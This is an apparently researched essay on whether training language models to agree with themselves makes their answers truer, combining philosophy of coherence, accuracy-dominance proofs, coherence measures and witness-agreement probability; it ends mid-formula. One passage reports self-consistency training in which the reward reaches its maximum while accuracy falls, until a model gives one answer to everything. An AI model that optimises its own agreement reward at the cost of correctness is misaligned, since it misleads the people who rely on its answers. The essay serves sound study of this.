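# Does making an AI system's judgments more coherent make them more likely to be true?

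## What coherence means, and what self-consistency training does

Self-consistency training is a group of methods for training a language model to give answers that agree with one another. The trainers supply questions but no correct answers. They assume that answers that fit together are more likely to be right than answers that clash. Philosophers who work with probability have studied this assumption for decades and have proved that it holds under some conditions and fails under others.

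Researchers are interested in self-consistency training because too few people can check models' answers. The usual training methods compare a model's answer with a known correct one or have people rate it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this limit the supervision bottleneck. Human labels cost too much at scale, and reliable ones become hard to get where models match or surpass the experts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add that models can learn to copy mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit flaws in human feedback. But developers can nearly always measure agreement among a model's own answers, by asking it the same question many times, or many related questions, and comparing the answers.

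### Three senses of coherence

Writers on this subject use "coherence" for three different properties, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

A set of judgments is logically consistent when all of them could be true together. Believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not is inconsistent. Consistent judgments can still often be wrong. Wen and colleagues had five people judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The labels were perfectly consistent, but on 100 test examples they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Consistency can also be hard to check, because claims that are consistent in pairs can be inconsistent as a set. For example, any two of these claims about a race could be true, but not all three: Ann finished ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, and Carla ahead of Ann.

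Degrees of belief, which philosophers also call credences, are probabilistically coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. A person who is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60% sure that it will not is incoherent, because the two figures must add up to 100%. The axioms don't determine which figures to choose. Being 90% sure of rain and 10% sure of no rain is coherent, and so is being 10% sure of rain and 90% sure of no rain.

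Philosophers usually use "coherence" to mean mutual support. Judgments support one another when the truth of some makes the others more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with three statements about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. None of these statements follows logically from the other two, yet each is more likely if the other two are true. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of statements as "congruent" if each is more probable given that all the others are true. A person's credences can be perfectly coherent in the probabilistic sense even if their beliefs have nothing to do with one another.

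Some accounts combine all three. Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) requires logical consistency and treats coherence beyond that as a matter of degree (set out in Hauptli, *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, 2013). Coherence increases with probabilistic consistency and with the number and strength of the inferential links between beliefs, and decreases when the system splits into unconnected parts or contains anomalies that its beliefs don't explain. BonJour gave no rule for weighing these factors against each other, so his account doesn't determine whether a system with more links is more coherent than one with fewer anomalies.

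### Coherence as justification

BonJour needed the concept of coherence for a theory of justification. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by cohering with the believer's other beliefs. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs, and that the rest build on these. The dispute grew partly out of a regress problem. If the reason for a belief is another belief, which also needs a reason, the chain must go on forever, stop somewhere, or circle back. BonJour rejected the picture of a chain and held that justification belongs primarily to the whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by being part of a sufficiently coherent system.

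Coherentism in this sense differs from the coherence theory of truth. On that theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains, what makes a proposition true is that it fits together with a particular set of propositions. BonJour took truth to be correspondence with a reality independent of what anyone believes. He therefore had to explain, as a coherence theorist of truth would not, why beliefs that match each other should also match the world. In a passage quoted by Hauptli (2013) in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, he accepts that a theory of justification must give a reason to think that whoever follows its standards is likely to arrive at truth. Such standards are usually called truth-conducive. Coherence is truth-conducive if more of it means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal.

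Two old objections make it look hard to show that coherence is linked to truth. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system could be highly coherent yet have no contact with the world. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. Most coherentists have replied by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In doing so, many concede that coherence can strengthen credibility that beliefs already have from elsewhere, but cannot create it from nothing. BonJour resisted that concession in 1985 and moved away from coherentism in later work.

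### Probability and independent reports

From the 1990s on, philosophers restated this dispute in the language of probability, and a handful of concepts is enough to follow it. The prior probability of a proposition A, written P(A), is its probability before some piece of evidence E comes in. The conditional probability P(A | E) is the probability of A given E. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

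The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds on A after seeing evidence E equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | A) / P(E | not A), which is how many times as probable the evidence is if A is true as if A is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose it rains on one day in five, and a weather app forecasts rain on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. A rain forecast then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds on rain from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability from 20% to 50%.

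Now a second app with the same record also forecasts rain. If the forecasts are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply, the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability of rain is 80%. Conditional independence means that once the truth is fixed, one report carries no information about the other:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

The two forecasts are still correlated, but only because both track the weather. If the second app just republishes the first one's forecast, the condition fails completely, and the probability of rain stays at 50% however many apps agree. Most real cases lie between these extremes. Proofs that agreement among witnesses is a sign of truth commonly assume conditional independence, so it matters a great deal whether a language model's answers come close to satisfying it.

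### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it assigns high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. A token is a word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same question can get different answers. The most frequent one is called the modal answer.

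Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, often with examples that carry gold labels, meaning correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives each sampled output a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. The reward may depend on whether an answer matches the gold label, or it may come from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Self-consistency methods use these same training procedures but change where the labels or rewards come from, in two main ways.

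One family of methods uses agreement among many answers to a single question. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples a batch of answers, treats the most frequent one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. If five of eight samples give 42 as the solution to an equation, those five earn the reward even if 42 is wrong. He and colleagues list many variants, including voting across rephrasings of the question, voting among several models, and grouping answers by meaning instead of exact wording. They also describe a closely related method that skips the vote and rewards the model for confidence, meaning that it concentrates its probability on few continuations. The voting methods all assume that answers that recur across samples are more likely to be correct. They also need answers that software can compare, so they suit mathematics better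 than essays.

Repeated samples are only partly like the two weather apps. Each sample is drawn independently from the model's probabilities, but the samples' errors are correlated because those probabilities are the same for every draw. If one sample contains a common misconception, the next forty will probably contain it too.

The other family measures how well answers to different questions fit together. Wen and colleagues start from a collection of claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and search for true-or-false labels that let a pretrained model predict each label from all the others. They call this mutual predictability and compute it by adding up the log probability that the model gives each claim's label, given all the other labelled claims. The score is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognizes, which may be correctness,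 although the formula contains no term for truth.

The measure is close to Lewis's congruence, which also compares each member of a set with all the others taken together. But congruence depends on whether the rest of the set *raises* a belief's probability, while mutual predictability depends on how high that probability is. Labelling every claim "true" therefore scores well, because each label is then trivial to predict. Wen and colleagues block this solution by subtracting a penalty for logical inconsistency, using simple pairwise rules, such as the rule that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right.

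Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define coherence slightly differently, as the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They link the search for a coherent set of answers to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state a person reaches by revising principles and judgments about cases until they no longer conflict. They also, in effect, reply to the isolation objection. The questions come without answers, but the probabilities come from a model pretrained on a great deal of text by people who were in contact with the world.

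### Whether a model ought to be coherent

For most purposes, a model's judgment can be taken to be its output, either the final answer in a sample or the label it attaches to a claim. Degrees of belief, or credences, are harder to define because a model assigns probabilities to tokens, not propositions. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the model whether a proposition is the case, adding up the probability of all the ways of assenting, and dividing by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. If "yes" gets 0.3, "no" gets 0.1 and evasive replies get the rest, the model's credence is 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can be incoherent. The method captures only the belief that answers reveal, and it would fail for a model able to lie.

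Hofweber and colleagues then argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not others. They hold that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. In their view, the internal states of a model that has only been pretrained should be judged by how well they help predict text. That text contains contradictions, so requiring the model to be consistent would work against its purpose. This problem doesn't arise for people, because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

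On their view, fine-tuning for truthfulness changes this because truth becomes part of the internal states' purpose. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so logical consistency becomes a norm. Probabilistic coherence also becomes a norm, because of a theorem by James Joyce (1998). The theorem shows that for any credences that violate the probability axioms, there are others that satisfy them and are closer to the truth however the world turns out.

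The argument has weaknesses, some of them acknowledged in the paper. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always true. A tuned model also retains what it learned in pretraining, so contradictions in its answers may be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of contradictory text. The argument also has a consequence for self-consistency training. If a model can aim at truth only through training that selects for truth, rewarding agreement among its answers does not by itself give it that aim. Appealing to a norm of rationality is therefore not enough to justify such a reward without evidence that the particular model's answers are more likely to be true when they agree.

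### Finding coherence and producing it

Such evidence can bear on two claims. One is that coherence *found* in a set of judgments is a sign that they are true. The other is that *producing* coherence, by changing judgments until they agree, makes them more likely to be true.

BonJour's argument linking coherence to truth is about coherence that we find in a system of beliefs rather than put there. When a system keeps receiving observations, any of them might contradict it. If it nevertheless stays coherent and stable over a long period, BonJour argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world. Hauptli doubts several steps, including whether the beliefs that count as observations really come from outside. But even if we grant those steps, the argument depends on there being no easier explanation of the coherence, and training that rewards agreement provides one.

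Training a model to agree with itself can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of samples. On another, it is right in 30% and gives the same wrong answer in the remaining 70%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 100% on the first question and falls to zero on the second. The samples then agree completely on both questions, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and an observer can no longer use it to judge which answer is right. He et al. reach the corresponding general result for rewards that a model generates from its own outputs. These rewards succeed when the model's initial confidence lines up with correctness and fail badly when it does not.

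Coherence and accuracy can diverge within a single training run. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes runs in which rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers improves its reasoning at first. Later the reward rises to its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a majority vote into chance variation from limited sampling and the bias of the majority itself. Drawing more samples reduces the chance variation but not the bias, which generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

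## Proofs about a set of judgments considered without its sources

The simplest proofs about coherence and truth use only the relations among the judgments in a set, not information about who or what produced them. In this setting, logical consistency, probabilistic coherence and mutual support have quite different connections to truth.

### Logical consistency

Any n yes-or-no questions whose answers don't constrain one another can be written as n pairs of contradictory statements, such as "the bridge opened before 1900" and "the bridge did not open before 1900". Marking exactly one statement in each pair as true always produces a consistent set. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this, and only one is right on every question. With ten questions, that is one in 1,024. Averaged over all the ways, half the statements marked true are true, the same as with coin flips, so consistency on its own is no evidence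 of accuracy here.

When questions constrain one another, fewer markings are consistent. Suppose a mathematics problem has three proposed solutions, X, Y and Z, and at most one can be right. Of the eight ways to mark them true or false, four follow that rule, because either one solution is marked true or none is. The correct marking is always one of these four, since a correct marking satisfies every valid rule. Wen and colleagues use a rule of this kind in their search for labels. But the rule doesn't determine how to fix a marking that breaks it. If X is the right solution and someone marks X and Y true and Z false, two of the three marks are correct. Changing either X or Y to false would make the marking consistent, but changing Y makes all three marks correct, while changing X leaves only one correct.

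Some inconsistencies may not need fixing. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 100 statements, each 95% likely to be true, with independent errors. On average five are false, and the chance that all 100 are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. She therefore says in the preface that the book contains at least one error. Her 101 statements now cannot all be true, yet she has excellent grounds for each of them. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. She could restore consistency by deleting the remark in the preface, but at 99.4% it is the statement in the book most likely to be true. She could also replace it with a claim that the book has no errors, but that claim has only a 0.6% chance of being true. Neither change would make the other 100 statements more accurate.

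The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a scoring scheme in which each true belief earns R points and each false one loses W, with W larger than R. Someone who believes two contradictory statements scores at most R − W, which is always worse than the zero they would score by believing neither. This argument does not apply to some larger inconsistent sets. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a person who believes of each ticket that it will lose has 99 true beliefs and one false one. With R = 1 and W = 9, the total is 90 whichever ticket wins. Dropping one of the beliefs makes the set consistent but lowers the expected total to 89.1.

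If a set of judgments is inconsistent, at least one of them is false. The inconsistency doesn't show which one, and the original set may still be more accurate than a consistent set that replaces it.

### Probabilistic coherence and accuracy dominance

A theorem supports coherence for degrees of belief, also called credences. It requires a measure of accuracy, usually squared error, also known as the Brier score. A true proposition has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its proposition's value. A lower score means greater accuracy.

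Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in a proposition A and 0.5 in its negation. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. If A is true, the total squared error is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If A is false, it is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Here is how two coherent replacements compare.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
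| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the error by 0.02 whether or not A is true, so the model can be sure this change helps without knowing the right answer. Moving to 0.1 and 0.9 makes the judgments just as coherent, but it multiplies the error almost fivefold if A is true.

For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. Philosophers say that the coherent set dominates the incoherent one. Bruno de Finetti began this line of work, using squared error to measure inaccuracy. James Joyce's 1998 theorem covers any measure of inaccuracy that meets a list of conditions, and Hofweber and colleagues base their norm for language models on it. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a version for a wide family of scores. They also proved that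 if a set of credences is coherent, no other set is at least as accurate in every case.

The proof is geometrical. A credence in A and a credence in not-A can be plotted as a point, with one credence on each axis. The corner (1, 0) represents A being true, and (0, 1) represents A being false. The coherent pairs are exactly the points on the straight line between these corners. The point (0.7, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4). The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either corner exceeds the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that corner by the squared length of the move, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more propositions, the line becomes a many-sided solid whose corners are the possible combinations of truth values, and moving from a point outside the solid to the nearest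 point on it still reduces the distance to every corner.

Predd and colleagues extend the argument to any continuous proper scoring rule by replacing squared distance with a more general kind of divergence. A rule is proper if forecasters always expect the best score from announcing the probability they really hold. With squared error, someone whose real credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. The plain distance between credence and truth is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a better score from exaggerating. It also doesn't guarantee that some coherent set of credences will be more accurate whatever the truth is. By plain distance, credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in its negation have a total error of 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if it is false, and no coherent pair does better in both cases. Predd and colleagues assume that the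 total score is a sum of scores for single propositions, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker conditions suffice.

Few coherent alternatives come with this guarantee, which matters for self-consistency training. Of the coherent replacements for 0.7 and 0.5, only those with a credence in A between about 0.588 and 0.608 reduce squared error whether or not A is true. The others reduce it in one case and increase it in the other. A reward for coherence alone is the same for all of these replacements, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to stop at the nearest one. The theorem also doesn't rank the coherent pairs, since each does better than any given other in some possible case. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the extreme example of a perfectly coherent forecaster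 who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

The guaranteed gain is not usually large either. It equals the squared distance to the nearest coherent point, so halving that distance cuts the gain to a quarter. Andrews and Sarkar measured how far real forecasts lie from coherence. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of overlapping events, such as a stock's next daily return falling in one range, in a neighbouring range, or in either. In one case a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the separate probabilities sum to 0.7833. Treating such figures as betting odds, they computed the largest guaranteed profit a gambler could make per unit staked. They show that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any single probability.

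The average distance varied a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while mean squared error per event varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The theorem helps explain this difference. When no probability needs to move by more than 0.002, moving to the nearest coherent probabilities can't guarantee a reduction in squared error of more than 0.002², or 0.000004, per event. Nearly all of such a model's error could therefore remain even if its probabilities were perfectly coherent.

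Making credences coherent can also change one that the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson in which someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. None of the pairs of credences that dominate this one assigns 0.7 to heads. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, which changes the one credence that matched the known chance. Given that chance, the original pair has an expected squared error of 0.51, the nearest coherent pair 0.465, and the pair 0.7 and 0.3 only 0.42. The nearest repair therefore helps, but someone who knows which credence to keep can do better, and coherence doesn't provide that knowledge. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have both defended the dominance argument against this case, but their defence concerns whether it is rational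 to remain incoherent and doesn't change these expected errors.

Another objection is that different scoring rules can yield different dominating credences, so a person might have no single change that is safe under all of them. The conflict is mild in the example of 0.7 and 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, the safe range for A is 0.592–0.613 instead of 0.588–0.608, and 0.6 lies in both ranges.

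Incoherence is still useful for detecting error when no one knows the truth. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared two routes to the same probability. A model might read reports from several news sources and estimate directly how likely a claim is to be true. In separate calls, it also estimates how likely it is that a certain source is careful, and how likely the claim is if that source is careful or careless. By the law of total probability, a weighted average of these conditional figures should equal the direct estimate:

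P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where z runs over the possible states of the source. If the direct estimate is 50% and the average comes to 80%, at least one of them must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, wherever the truth lies. A gap between the two routes therefore puts a lower limit on the larger error. A small gap puts no upper limit on it, since both figures can be wrong together.

The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and larger for the five other models. Potash had the exact correct probability for every item, so he could also check whether the direct answer or the weighted average was more accurate when the gap was wide. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weighted average was closer to the correct probability on 16 of 25 such items. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Replacing direct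 answers with weighted averages would have made all three models coherent, but on these items it would have improved Gemini's answers and made the other two models' answers worse.

### Mutual support and the probability that everything is true

Mutual support is the sense of coherence that coherentists had in mind, and in 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that it isn't truth-conducive. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) reproduces their example. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder, that several witnesses claim to have seen him do it, and that he is guilty. She also believes that a credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time, which fits badly with the rest. Then she finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the distant witness mistook for him. Once she adds the belief about the twin, her beliefs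 fit together.

The enlarged set is more coherent, but it is less likely to be true as a whole. For any set S and further belief T,

P(S and T) = P(S) × P(T | S)

and the last factor is below 1 unless S makes T certain. If the original beliefs have a 50% chance of all being true, and the twin is 90% likely given those beliefs, the enlarged set has a 45% chance. Klein and Warfield concluded that more coherence can mean a lower probability of truth.

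Merricks accepted the arithmetic but thought the probability that a set contains no falsehood was the wrong standard. Under that standard, nobody can become better justified by learning something new and independent, and the best policy is to believe almost nothing. He proposed considering the probability of particular beliefs instead. Dunnit's guilt is more probable given the motive, the witnesses and the twin than given the motive and the witnesses alone, and adding the twin makes none of the detective's earlier beliefs less likely.

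This is a good reply to Klein and Warfield, but it depends on how the detective came by her new belief. The twin's existence, rather than her belief in it, makes Dunnit's guilt more probable. If she had made the twin up to save her case, her beliefs would fit together just as well, but Dunnit would be no more likely to be guilty than before. Merricks's defence therefore supports coherence that she finds through investigation, but not coherence that she produces by adding whatever belief would remove the tension.

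Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, objected that Klein and Warfield's result doesn't count against BonJour's theory because it compares unconditional probabilities. BonJour's claim concerns beliefs that an actual person has held over time, so the relevant quantity is the probability that they are true *given* that history. Adding a belief to the set also changes the facts to take into account, so the inequality above no longer determines which set is more probable. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, agreed that the relevant probability is the one given the reports, but suspected that in BonJour's theory the observations provide all the support for the beliefs' truth and coherence adds nothing.

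### Measuring coherence

The detective's story relies on an intuition that one set is more coherent than another. Philosophers needed a formula for coherence to prove anything general. C. I. Lewis's congruence is only a yes-or-no property, and Olsson describes a case in which it gives the wrong result. Suppose that in some town all and only students like to party, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and a very few people in their eighties are students. Now consider the claims that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each claim is more probable given the other three, so the set is congruent, even though the first two claims make the last two very unlikely.

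Two simple coherence measures have dominated the discussion. Tomoji Shogenji proposed the ratio of the probability that both propositions are true to what that probability would be if they were independent:

ratio(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A ratio above 1 means that each proposition raises the probability of the other. Olsson and David Glass independently proposed a measure of overlap, the share of the cases in which at least one proposition is true that make both true:

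overlap(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It runs from 0 for propositions that exclude each other to 1 for propositions that are true in exactly the same cases.

The formulas can rank sets in opposite orders. For example, suppose two common claims each have probability 0.5 and are true together with probability 0.4, while two rare claims each have probability 0.1 and are true together with probability 0.05.

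| Pair | Probability that both are true | Ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common claims | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Rare claims | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 | 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 |

The ratio is three times as high for the rare claims, although they are only an eighth as likely to be true together. Overlap gives the more probable pair the higher score here, but not always. If two claims each have probability 0.1 and are true in exactly the same circumstances, their overlap is the maximum of 1, compared with 0.67 for the common claims, but their joint probability is only 0.1.

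The ratio tends to be higher for improbable claims, which would harm a method that chooses labels to maximize coherence. Marking both rare claims true gives a ratio of 5 but has a 5% chance of being right, while marking both false gives a ratio of 1.05 and has an 85% chance. Overlap is higher for the more probable choice here, at 0.89 against 0.33. It can also favour the less probable choice, though the error is smaller. If A and B are both true with probability 0.41, A alone with 0.35 and B alone with 0.24, the overlap is higher for "A and not B" (0.46) than for "A and B" (0.41).

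Shogenji knew that specific beliefs cause this problem. Olsson (2001) recounts Shogenji's example in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive*. It contrasts a person who believes only vague things, such as that some rocks are heavier than others, with the whole body of medical science. The vague beliefs are almost certainly all true but have little to do with one another, while medical science is highly coherent but almost certainly contains errors. Shogenji thought the comparison unfair and proposed comparing only sets with the same "total individual strength", meaning the product of the members' separate probabilities. Under that restriction, a higher ratio always goes with a higher joint probability.

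The proof is one line of algebra, because the joint probability equals the ratio multiplied by the total individual strength. Olsson objected that the result, like Klein and Warfield's, concerns unconditional probabilities, which imply nothing about beliefs that someone actually holds. He also denied that it is fair to hold total individual strength fixed. A drug trial can reasonably keep the patients' diet fixed, but a study of a way of life that includes diet cannot. Individual strength is the denominator of Shogenji's own formula, so holding it fixed removes part of what the formula measures. The restriction is also of little use for choosing labels, because changing a label can change the total individual strength. For example, switching the two rare claims from true to false raises the product of their probabilities from 0.01 to 0.81.

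A different defect of overlap is that it never rises when a set grows, as Hartmann and Trpin (2023) point out in *Why Coherence Matters*. Adding a proposition can never increase the probability that all members are true, and can never reduce the probability that at least one is. In their example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit together poorly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin", but this addition doesn't raise the overlap, though it does raise the ratio. By the same reasoning, overlap doesn't rise when the detective learns of the twin. Anyone who measures coherence by overlap can thus reject Klein and Warfield's example, but only by denying that learning of the twin made her beliefs more coherent, which was the most plausible part of the story.

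Hartmann and Trpin also describe a party that two guests are each likely to attend, although one tends to avoid the other. Reports that both came have an overlap of 0.55. For two guests who rarely go to parties but enjoy each other's company, the overlap is only 0.26, even though the reports intuitively fit together better. The ratios, 0.95 and 3.6, match the intuition. Hartmann and Trpin's own measure divides the actual overlap by the overlap the propositions would have if they were independent. It ranks the two pairs in the table in the same order as the ratio does, giving 2 for the common claims and 6.3 for the rare ones.

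Other measures also consider relations between parts of the set. Branden Fitelson's scores the departure from independence within subsets as well as in the whole set, with 0 as the value for independent propositions. Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs average the support that separate parts of the set give each other. Schubert and Olsson (2012) explain in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs* that, for three propositions, this means comparing each proposition with each of the others, and each with the other two combined. Support can be the amount or the factor by which one proposition raises another's probability. Such measures quickly become impractical as the set grows. Hartmann and Trpin count 1.7 billion calculations for twenty propositions under a related measure, which needs half as many as Douven and Meijs's, and a data set for training a language model may contain thousands of questions.

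Some of this disagreement arises because "coherence" covers several ideas. Schubert and Olsson distinguish agreement, striking agreement and mutual support. Two witnesses who name the same three suspects agree as fully as two who name only Steve, so the overlap is 1 in both cases. But agreement on Steve alone is more striking, and its ratio is higher. Olsson doubted that intuitions are clear enough to single out one formula.

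Every measure also depends on how someone divides a set of beliefs into propositions. Ken Akiba objected that joining all of a person's beliefs with "and" gives a single proposition with the same content, and the ratio for a single proposition is always 1. Shogenji replied that beliefs should count as separate when they have separate sources, but a list of propositions doesn't include their sources. A paragraph from a language model could count as one claim or ten, and all ten would come from one source.

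One candidate measure of coherence is the probability that all the members of a set are true. It is truth-conducive by definition, since more coherence means a higher joint probability. Olsson considered this measure and rejected it because it ignores how far the propositions agree. Qiu and colleagues' definition of coherence for language models has the same form. A search that maximizes it avoids the mistake with the rare claims, provided that the probabilities are right. But these probabilities are the model's own, for one string of answers following another. If the model assigns a higher probability to a popular misconception than to the truth, the misconception is the more coherent answer by this definition.

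## Proofs about agreement between independent, partly reliable sources

Coherence can be much stronger evidence when something is known about where the judgments came from. In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the example of several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each account on its own is weak evidence, and the story may be improbable to begin with, but Lewis held that their agreement can make it highly probable. There are so many possible false stories that witnesses who weren't telling the truth would hardly ever tell the same one. He compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot.

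BonJour used the example in 1985 to defend coherentism. He treated the beliefs that come to a person spontaneously, for instance through the senses, like reports from separate witnesses. Lewis held that each report must have some credibility of its own before agreement can add to it, but BonJour thought it was enough for the reports to be independent. Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, quotes a passage in which BonJour extends this even to witnesses known to be habitual liars.

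### How agreeing reports add up

Let h be the prior probability of a proposition A. Each of n witnesses asserts A with probability p if it is true and with probability q if it is false. If the reports are conditionally independent, the probability that all n witnesses assert A is pⁿ if A is true and qⁿ if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | n reports) = h pⁿ / (h pⁿ + (1 − h) qⁿ)

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, derive this formula as the maximum-coherence case of a more general model. Each report multiplies the odds on A by p/q. Suppose h is 0.1, p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, so each report multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table compares such witnesses with two other kinds.

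| Agreeing reports | Independent, p = 0.6, q = 0.4 | Independent, p = q | One witness with p = 0.6, q = 0.4, and the rest copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Witnesses with p = q are just as likely to assert A when it is false as when it is true. One such report leaves the probability of A unchanged, and so does any number of them, because the ratio p/q is 1 and multiplying 1 by itself still gives 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer used this fact in 1997 to argue against pure coherentism, the view that beliefs with no support of their own can justify one another by cohering. If "no support of their own" means that P(A | one report) = P(A), and "independent" means conditionally independent, then the reports can't justify anything together either.

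A witness who copies another's report adds no evidence. Olsson points out that if one witness only slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still counts. He also notes that agreement adds nothing when witnesses are fully reliable, because a single report is already conclusive.

Witnesses can also support each other without saying the same thing. In an example of Olsson's, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Suppose that each claim has a prior probability of 0.1, that both are true with probability 0.08, and that the witnesses are as reliable as those in the first column of the table. Helen's report raises the probability that Robert has a gun to 0.14. Because criminals are more likely to own guns, Peter's report then raises it to 0.19, nearly as high as if he had also said that Robert has a gun. The figure would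 stay at 0.14 if the two claims were unrelated, or if Peter's report were no evidence about whether Robert is a criminal. Olsson proved in 2002 that, in general, independent reports that lack individual credibility leave the joint probability of their contents unchanged, however well those contents fit together.

Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, separate two claims in Lewis's work. The negative claim is that coherence has no effect unless each item has some credibility of its own, which is correct given conditional independence. The positive claim is that coherence among independent items does raise the probability of a conclusion. Lewis also wrote that the initial credibility need not be known as long as it is above zero. Olsson objects that the final probability depends heavily on the initial credibility. Starting from a prior of 0.1, twenty agreeing witnesses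 with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 raise the probability to 0.997, while twenty with p = 0.51 and q = 0.49 raise it only to 0.20. An observer who knows only that the witnesses are better than useless can't tell which figure to adopt.

### Agreement on an unlikely answer

BonJour's remark about habitual liars is partly right, because a witness who is usually wrong can still be informative. But suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, and two independent witnesses are each right 30% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 0.16, so agreement makes their answer less credible.

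Now suppose that the question has k equally likely answers, and that witnesses who are wrong choose evenly among the wrong ones. For two agreeing witnesses who are each right with probability p, Huemer's formula gives

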